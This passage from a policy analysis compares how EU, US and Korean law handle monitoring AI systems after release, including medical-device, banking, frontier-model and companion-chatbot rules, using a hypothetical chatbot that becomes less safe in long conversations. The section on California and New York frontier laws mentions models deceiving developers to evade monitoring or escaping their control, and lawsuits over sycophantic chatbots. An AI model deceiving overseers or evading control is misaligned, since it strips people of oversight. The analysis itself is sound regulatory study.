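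The second situation comes close to a duty to maintain one specific behaviour after release. If users discover in June how to get round a filter that worked in March, the provider cannot rely on the March tests. It has to respond to misuse that it sees or that others report, though the preamble limits this to measures reasonable for the particular system. The text doesn't set a failure rate or test length, or expressly require the provider to search for new failures. But safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the result or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and that would be hard to demonstrate without repeated testing. A filter that blocked a direct request but failed after an hour of persuasion would be a poor defence if users could easily repeat the method.

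Lawmakers could write this rule because they could specify fairly precisely what the system must not produce. Even so, they needed a long paragraph in the preamble, with exceptions for cartoons, medical images and virtual clothes fitting. A similar rule on safe replies to suicidal users would have to define a safe reply, and what counts as safe depends much more on the person and the conversation.

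### Medical devices in the United States

Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device in US law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such devices before they go on sale. A significant change to a device can require another review, which is impractical for software that developers want to update every few weeks. To address this, the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effects the changes could have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical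 Devices*, 2025).

Under such a plan, the manufacturer tests the changed device against performance requirements set in the plan, and the device must also remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the change fails, the manufacturer holds it back. The FDA becomes involved again when a change falls outside the plan. This is probably the most developed arrangement anywhere for controlling drift between versions, although the guidance is not binding and a manufacturer need not have a plan. But the tests begin with a deliberate change, so if patients start to use an unchanged device differently, the plan does not by itself prompt anyone to check its performance.

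The FDA has been working on that second problem since at least January 2025, when it issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still intended to publish a final version, and an FDA list of planned guidance puts it on the B-list, the second of two groups. The agency has also asked for public comment, due by December 2025, on practical ways to measure how AI devices, including generative ones, perform in real use (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

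In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper covers testing before release, based on benchmarks and clinical confirmation, and several possible ways to monitor devices after release in proportion to their risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) concludes that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, and warns that the familiar concepts may be difficult to apply to it. For now, the FDA has a working procedure for planned changes, but its methods for monitoring generative devices in use are mostly still proposals.

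US manufacturers of medical devices must already report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent, because it requires reports only of serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that have led to harm or a breach of fundamental rights.

### Banks

US bank supervisors have recommended ongoing monitoring of models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. They had mainly statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of default. They advised banks to check that a model still performs as intended as products, customers and markets change. The most important check compares the model's forecasts with what later happened. If a model predicted that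 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has a clear measurement and baseline.

The bank itself acts on the result by adjusting, restricting or replacing the model. Staff who did not build the model should examine it independently and have enough authority to challenge those who did. Supervisors review how well the bank manages these steps. The guidance is not a regulation, but a bank with poor controls can expect criticism from its examiners.

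A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays or defaults, but it may never learn whether a customer acted on a chatbot's bad advice, so it would need a person or a judge model to score the chatbot's replies. The agencies' 2026 revision of the guidance appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, the oldest of the three monitoring regimes does not directly cover language models, and banks that use them must rely on their general duties to manage risk.

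Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system meets its monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules in financial-services law. This avoids duplicate procedures, but the monitoring is only as good as those rules, which lawmakers did not write for chatbots.

### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, places the duty on the federal agency using the AI. It covers "high-impact" uses, in which AI is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system and assess its likely effects before using it. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it, through testing and periodic human review, for harm to its performance or security and for effects on the public.

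Under the memorandum, this monitoring should detect changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the context of use or in the data. Those are two of the three ways a released model can depart from its tests. Conversation length is not listed, though an agency could treat unusually long conversations as a change in context. The baseline comes from the agency's own earlier testing and assessment, so an agency that tested only short exchanges has no baseline for long ones.

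When the agency finds a problem, it must reduce the risk, and it must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency usually cannot retrain the model, which belongs to a contractor, and it may not know that the contractor has changed the model unless the contract requires notice.

### The test case as a general chatbot and as a medical product

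The hypothetical product is a general chatbot, so it falls outside nearly all of these rules. Conversation with people at risk of self-harm is not one of the AI Act's eight areas, and a company that offers its chatbot for general use has not given it a medical purpose. Even after December 2027, the high-risk rules would not require anyone to look for the fall from 99% to 90%, report it or repair it. The FDA would have no device to regulate, and the intimate-image ban concerns a different behaviour. An agency that used the chatbot to assess patients' risk of suicide would have to monitor that use under M-25-21, but not the chatbot's use by millions of other people.

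Suppose the company sells the same chatbot as a treatment for depression. In the EU the chatbot is then a medical device, and medical device law already requires the manufacturer to monitor it after release. If an independent body must assess it, it is also a high-risk AI system, and the AI Act's duties apply from 2 August 2028. If the company puts it on the market before that date, those duties will apply only after a significant change in design. The company can combine the monitoring plans required by the two laws.

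Once those duties apply, the company must look for declining performance, but it might still miss this decline. A plan that tracked only the overall rate would barely show it, since that rate falls only to 98.9%. The company would have a clear discrepancy to correct if its instructions for use declared 99% accuracy for conversations of any length, but not if they declared an average of 98.9%, although users would receive the same replies in either case.

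Nobody has reported an injury, so Article 73 of the AI Act would not require a report. Even a death would normally be reported through the system for medical devices, because the Act requires reports on such products only for breaches of fundamental rights. If a clinic using the product learned of the 90% figure and had reason to believe that patients were in danger, Article 26 would oblige it to inform the provider and the authorities and to suspend use, even before anyone was injured.

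In the United States the answer depends more on when the weakness arose. If an update in April caused it and the manufacturer had a change control plan, the manufacturer should have tested the update against the plan's performance requirements. Those tests could have revealed the fault only if they used long conversations. If the weakness already existed in March, there was no change to test under the plan. Once the manufacturer became aware of unsafe replies, it would have to decide whether they amounted to a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it recurred. It would be hard to argue that they did not when the product treats depression and gives unsafe answers to suicidal patients.

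## The view that a specific duty is still missing

No US federal statute expressly requires a company to keep testing a general-purpose chatbot after releasing it. In the EU, the express duty to monitor the most capable models is in a voluntary code. Some researchers therefore want a dedicated legal duty to monitor AI after release, and they want governments to do much more of the monitoring.

### The argument for a dedicated duty

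An early version of the argument concerned governments more than companies. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments themselves measure the capabilities and impacts of AI systems, and contract out parts of the work. They argued that governments lacked detailed, timely information about AI, and that companies would exploit this to release technology that harms third parties.

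Later work puts more weight on the limits of testing before release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a system may perform differently in a new setting or when connected to another tool, such as a web browser, and that testers can't anticipate every use or what will happen when two AI systems interact. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real-world conditions, and recommends combining them with incident reporting and post-market monitoring.

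Records of real use could show what the tests missed, but companies hold most of them, and often no single company has them all. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that a model's developer may not see how people use the apps that other companies build on it. Those companies may be unable to share the data because of privacy restrictions or competition. With no agreement on who is responsible, each company can say that another is. Developers' voluntary reports do not make up for the missing records. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined in key areas.

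Incident reports give outsiders some information, but usually after someone has suffered harm. They also don't show how common a problem is. If a regulator receives 20 reports about a chatbot in one month and 40 in the next, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may have used it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) therefore proposes linking incident reports to data on how people use AI. It argues that civil-society groups now do most of the monitoring, with little money and little access to companies' records, and that governments should take the lead because they can compel companies to provide the data.

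More recent evidence supports much of this, though voluntary disclosure has improved in places. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading providers made significant progress in sharing usage data and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, where the others made only limited progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented incidents were increasing while developers' transparency had declined in 2025. Without usage figures, nobody can say how much of that increase reflects wider use.

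### What the duty would require

Stein and Dunlop want governments to set monitoring standards and compel companies to monitor and report. Companies would have to give vetted researchers access and should make a senior member of staff accountable for risks after release. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments expand their role gradually. Governments could start cheaply by collecting evidence of harm from public sources, and later make companies report major incidents or appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints. Stein and colleagues also point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office oblige businesses to answer surveys. Governments could use a similar power over AI companies to find out how many people use a chatbot and how often they use it for therapy or medical questions.

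Pratt and Tanjaya recommended that policymakers commit to funding this work by September 2025 and draw up plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026. They wanted governments to also monitor the use of models above an agreed threshold of risk or capability by March 2027.

Supporters of a specific duty often cite medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population and can add a warning or withdraw the drug. But Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that such schemes have had mixed results. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. A duty to collect information may therefore achieve little unless someone has the power and resources to act on it.

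These proposals would mostly collect information about who uses AI, for what purpose and with what consequences. If a regulator learned that 3% of a chatbot's conversations resembled therapy, it would know that those conversations deserved attention, but not whether the replies got worse after 200 turns. To find that out, someone has to score the replies or run the same test items at different conversation lengths. Stein and Dunlop consider ongoing testing necessary, but a law could require all the usage data they want without requiring such testing.

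Some newer proposals have a different aim. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, so that governments know when to restrain the development of dangerous AI. Those reports could reveal that a model had become able to automate AI research, but they probably wouldn't reveal that it had become less careful with people in crisis.

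### Three laws on frontier developers

Several governments have passed laws specifically about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. If these laws already required monitoring after release, the case for a new duty would be much weaker.

California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). South Korea became the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier AI when its AI Basic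 Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Some of the Korean details below come from a draft government notice described by the law firm Baker Botts.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, subject to further criteria |
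| What companies must disclose | A safety framework, and a public report on each new or substantially modified model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed at least every two years | Results of safety measures, submitted to the government after three months and then yearly (draft) |
| What counts as an incident | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same | A serious incident (draft) |
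| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same situation | Seven days (draft) |
| Duty to look for gradual change | None | None, though regulators may add reporting requirements | A general duty to manage risks throughout the system's life |

The frameworks under the California and New York laws describe how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without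 meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident can be harm from such a risk, or a death or injury that results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but the developer will probably learn of it only by monitoring the model. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California after discovering it, and 72 hours in New York after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, so a company that monitors less will tend to have less to report.

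California's lawmakers seem to have regarded incident reporting as a form of monitoring. SB 53's opening findings state that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive testing before release and continued testing afterwards, but the governor vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* points out that SB 53 has no such testing regime. New York lawmakers removed third-party audits from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This history supports the view that a duty is missing, because legislators in both states considered stronger checks that did not become law.

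Neither state requires developers to reassess a released model at regular intervals. A large developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For models it uses internally, it must send the state a summary of any such assessments every three months, unless it has arranged another reasonable schedule. A state agency could therefore hear more often about a model used only by the company's staff than about one with millions of users.

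Public bodies will see some trends. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents from January 2027, and New York's new office within its Department of Financial Services must do the same from 2028. But these reports will mainly cover rare and extreme events, and would not show a gradual decline in a chatbot's replies.

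New York's office can also add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. This is probably the easiest way to strengthen either state law, since it needs no new legislation. The office could plausibly require companies to publish the results of any repeated tests they run on released models. It is less clear that the office could require companies to run the tests, because the text mentions reporting and publication, and any new requirement must be consistent with the act's purpose, which concerns catastrophic risk.

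South Korea's law comes closest to requiring companies to keep monitoring their systems. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026) reports that operators of high-performance AI may have to maintain a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout a system's life cycle. The other criteria for such systems include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration. The draft notice would also require a report within one month of a material change or a new risk. This resembles the EU code's rule on updating Model Reports and has the same weakness, because a company can report a new risk only after finding it.

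### The test case under the three laws

Suppose the model behind the hypothetical chatbot exceeds the computing threshold and its developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. The California and New York laws would still not require the company to look for, report or repair the fall from 99% to 90%. Unsafe replies to people at risk of self-harm are not a catastrophic risk as the laws define it, because the harm would occur in many separate conversations and the replies do not fit any of the three kinds of conduct. Even a death would probably not be a critical safety incident unless it resulted from a loss of control. If an update in April caused the weakness and substantially modified the model, the company would have to publish a new report on the model's intended uses and catastrophic risks, but the report would not have to cover the model's replies to people in crisis.

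The narrow definition of risk is only part of the problem. Suppose instead that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon in short conversations, but only 90% after 200 turns. This risk clearly falls under the company's framework, but the framework only has to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company would have to retest the released model only if its own framework promised this, and it would normally have no incident to report until someone was harmed.

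The Korean law could cover the original case if harm to vulnerable users counts as a risk that the company must manage. The company would then have to manage that risk for as long as it offered the chatbot, and under the draft notice it would have one month to report the fault after finding it. But the company might never find the fault, because it could manage risks throughout the system's life without testing any conversation as long as 200 turns.

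### Whether published frameworks fill the gap

Supporters of the state laws can reply that a developer can be held to the framework it publishes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. The maximum in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance. If a company promised in its framework to test its released models every three months at short and long context, the attorney general could sue it for stopping.

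This improves considerably on voluntary promises, which a company could quietly abandon. A developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body published a method for testing models in long conversations, developers would probably have to explain whether and how they used it to assess catastrophic risk.

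But the company decides what to promise, and the penalties give it a reason to be vague, because a promise to "monitor models as appropriate" is harder to break than a promise to run particular tests every three months. New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which may help a little. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a justification. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, whereas the EU can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them.

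The frameworks have to cover only catastrophic risk, so most companies have no legal reason to include commitments about suicidal users. The reply is therefore a good answer to the complaint that companies can ignore their own commitments, but it does not help when a company never made the relevant one.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could override the state laws before anyone knows how well they work. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and a safety group criticised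 it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The audits are the part most relevant to monitoring after release. They would reveal drift only if auditors tested the live product, including in long conversations, instead of just checking the company's paperwork.

Other bills concentrate on reporting and oversight. One from late June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but the full House had not voted on any of them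 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill to override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, could apply to a company that never tested long conversations if a court or regulator decided that a reasonable company would have done so. But that decision might come only after someone had been hurt.

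Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could examine records that companies do not share with outsiders, and could follow a model's behaviour over time if their work continued after its release.

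Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

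## Companion-chatbot laws and the length of conversations

US states have been quicker than Congress to regulate companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. The state laws cover everyday conversations, including ones about suicide, and many set rules that depend on how long a conversation has lasted. They are therefore the closest US law comes to regulating long conversations. But the rules about length mostly concern the time a person spends talking, and they do not address whether the chatbot's replies are still safe after that time.

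### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Its definition of a companion chatbot, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), depends on whether a system "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of what the company intended. The law firm ZwillGen therefore expects the law to cover most general-purpose language models. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or technical assistance, so a chatbot that also discusses a user's divorce would not qualify for that exemption.

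An operator, meaning a company that offers such a chatbot to Californians, may not let it talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours it must also remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

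From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report describes the operator's protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret, because if a chatbot became worse at recognising suicidal users late in conversations, it would issue fewer referrals, and a reader could conclude that fewer users were in crisis.

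Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", though the legal news site Mondaq points out that the law does not specify any. These methods measure users' state of mind, so an operator could apply them perfectly without scoring the chatbot's replies.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation arose, including when the chatbot prompted it, and to undergo regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers left both requirements out of the final law.

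### Reminders in other states and in China

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, it requires a notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), and at least every three hours after that, telling users they are not communicating with a human. Adults as well as minors get the notice. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the measure, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the interruption can stop people from becoming emotionally attached to the software.

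Eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026), and all of them require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Their rules on reminders differ, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Oregon and Washington also limit techniques for keeping users engaged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

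China's rules cover AI services that imitate human interaction. Five government bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required providers to file a security assessment when they launched or materially changed a human-like feature, or when their service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The Chinese details in the table come from the December draft.

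| Law and starting date | Users covered | Interval or limit | Reports and other duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, January 2026 | All for the protocol, known minors for reminders | Reminder every 3 hours | Yearly report from July 2027 | Injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119, July 2027 | Children, and everyone if the operator does not determine ages | 1 hour per session, 2 hours a day | Risk assessments, audits every two years | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
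| New York companion law, November 2025 | All | Notice at the start and every 3 hours | Self-harm protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B, January 2027 | Minors, and users of unchecked age | Applies at any point in a conversation | Age checks | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | All | Reminder every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | Self-harm protocol | Injured users can claim their losses, with an increase of up to triple, capped at $25,000 |
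| China's interim measures, July 2026 | All | Prompt after 2 hours (draft) | Security assessment (draft) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service (draft) |

Someone who sends one message a minute reaches turn 200 after three hours and 20 minutes. Under a three-hour rule, that person will have received one reminder since the conversation began. The reminder may persuade some people to stop, but it does not change the model's next reply.

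### California's time limits

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). From July 2027, an operator that admits children must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings.

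The text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and the bill sets no later date for the deletion. State law may therefore require neither reminders nor time limits for children in the first half of 2027.

Besides limiting time, SB 1119 requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it identifies, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, which would include many cases of drift between versions. The assessment must summarise "any evaluation" of each type of harm and describe the methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it did nothing else. The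 law does not specify which evaluations to run or how long the test conversations should be.

Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. After its first audit, an operator also needs one before releasing a modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditors have to document how the operator tested its safeguards, but they don't have to test the chatbot themselves. The only test that operators must repeat on a fixed schedule is of the interface. Every two years, they have to check with real children and parents that people can find and use the safety features.

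The June draft would have required more monitoring than the final law does. *SB 1119* (2026), the committee's analysis of that draft, describes annual audits and risk assessments that would have had to consider data from actual use. The final law requires neither. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the draft unless lawmakers amended requirements they considered too prescriptive.

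### Where the laws reach the replies themselves

None of these laws expressly requires a company to measure whether its chatbot's replies remain safe late in a conversation. Two come fairly close.

Under SB 1119, an operator may let a chatbot carry information from one conversation to the next by default only for users aged 16 or 17, and only if it has "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures for children. These guardrails can be controls that stop the chatbot from using its memory to return to risky topics, or technical controls based on research, "including limits on multiturn conversations". California's lawmakers evidently knew that safeguards can weaken as a child keeps using a chatbot. The best argument that the law requires operators to test their guardrails is that they would struggle to show the guardrails were effective without testing them.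 But an operator can avoid the clause by leaving memory off, and a single conversation can still grow very long without memory.

The other is New York's S9051B, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It prohibits operators from offering minors a chatbot with any of twelve categories of unsafe feature. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that encouraging self-harm is among the banned behaviours. The ban applies to features that appear "at any point in a conversation", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A company whose chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm at turn 200 therefore could not defend itself by showing that the chatbot had behaved well at turn 1.

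This gives companies a strong reason to test long conversations, even without an express duty to do so. The strength of that reason depends on how courts interpret "design features", the law's term for what it bans. A company could argue that an occasional bad reply is a malfunction rather than a design feature. The state would have a better case if the company knew of the failures and kept offering the chatbot unchanged.

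China's draft also contained a general duty to monitor safety while a service was running and to correct deviations promptly. This duty is closer to post-deployment monitoring than anything in the US reminder laws. It could plausibly cover replies that get worse over a conversation, but the draft included no test for finding them.

### What federal and state enforcers asked for

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The orders covered several topics, including how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release, particularly on children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had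 to answer, but one that did little monitoring could comply by saying so.

State attorneys general made more specific requests. On 9 December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic outputs flatter users or endorse whatever they already believe, and delusional ones are, roughly, false or likely to mislead. The attorneys general requested 16 safeguards, listed in the California committee's analysis, including safety tests before release, independent audits, public logs of incidents, and published timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs. If a company could not stop dangerous outputs, they wanted it to recall the product.

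Several of these safeguards would require monitoring after release, since a company can't log or respond to outputs it has not detected. The letter's list of safeguards did not mention a particular conversation length. The letter could not impose new legal duties, but it indicated what attorneys general might consider reasonable when they apply existing consumer-protection laws.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young people, and mentioned parental controls and break reminders.

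Arizona's case shows that this approach can work without a chatbot statute. The state's governor vetoed a companion-chatbot bill in June. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, then sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). If courts accept claims of this kind, a company that advertises its chatbot as safe will need evidence that it is safe in actual conversations, including long ones. But the lawsuits could discourage testing, because a company's own bad results might become evidence against it.

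### Whether time limits can stand in for testing

Critics of time limits and reminders can point out that these measures don't change the chatbot itself. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, observed in a report that chatbots seem misleadingly human despite reminders that they are not real. Some harm can also occur in very little time. The committee's analysis cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced that they were right.

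Time is also an imperfect measure of how much text the model is processing. California's limit applies to a session, and SB 1119 lets users aged 16 and 17 return to a stored conversation later. At one message a minute, a 17-year-old who used the full two hours each day would reach turn 200 of the same conversation on the second day. Adults can usually continue as long as they like. The committee's analysis includes the case of a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which, according to a lawsuit, ChatGPT encouraged him. New York's rule would have required one further notice during those four hours. SB 243 would not have required a break reminder, because he was an adult.

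The main defence of time limits is that authorities can enforce them now. An investigator with a test account and a clock can find out within a few hours whether a chatbot gives its reminders or ends a session. Nobody has to define a safe reply, choose a judge model or read private conversations. Limits may also reduce harms that better replies would not, such as lost sleep or dependence on the chatbot. The sponsors of SB 1119 had this broader aim. *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026) describes it as addressing "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions by children".

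The reply makes a convincing case for time limits, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Suppose a chatbot's share of safe replies falls steadily from 99% at the start of a conversation to 90% at turn 200. If a one-hour limit ended the conversation at turn 60, the share would stay above 96%. If the whole fall happened in the first 50 turns, the same limit would come too late. Lawmakers can set a limit without knowing which pattern is typical, but they need tests of long conversations to know whether an hour is short enough.

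### The test case under California's law

SB 243 almost certainly covers the hypothetical general-purpose chatbot. Its operator must have a protocol for users at risk of self-harm, but does not have to look for the fall from 99% to 90% or tell anyone about it. The operator's yearly reports, which start in July 2027, will include its protocols and number of referrals, but not how often the chatbot replied unsafely.

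It is less clear whether the operator must fix the fault. If some of the unsafe replies left out the crisis referral, a user could argue that the operator had not maintained its protocol. But under SB 243 only someone who has suffered an injury can sue, and nobody has reported one.

Suppose the same events happened in 2028, with SB 1119 fully in force, and the chatbot was open to children. If an update in April caused the weakness and materially changed the chatbot's performance, the operator would have had to assess the risk to children before releasing the update, but the assessment would not have had to include long conversations. If the weakness dated from March, the operator would not have to do another assessment until it next substantially modified the chatbot.

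SB 1119 is stronger once the operator knows about the problem. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging children to harm themselves, and that duty continues after release. A public prosecutor can bring a case before anyone is injured. An operator that had seen the 90% figure and done nothing would risk a penalty of up to $15,000 for each affected child. For users the operator had established were adults, the outcome would still depend on SB 243.

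## The view that mandates should wait for better measurement

Some people want governments to publish guidance first, and to impose duties only when the methods of measurement are reliable, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot's replies have become less safe. A law that requires a chatbot to end a session after an hour doesn't have this problem, since there is an agreed way to measure time.

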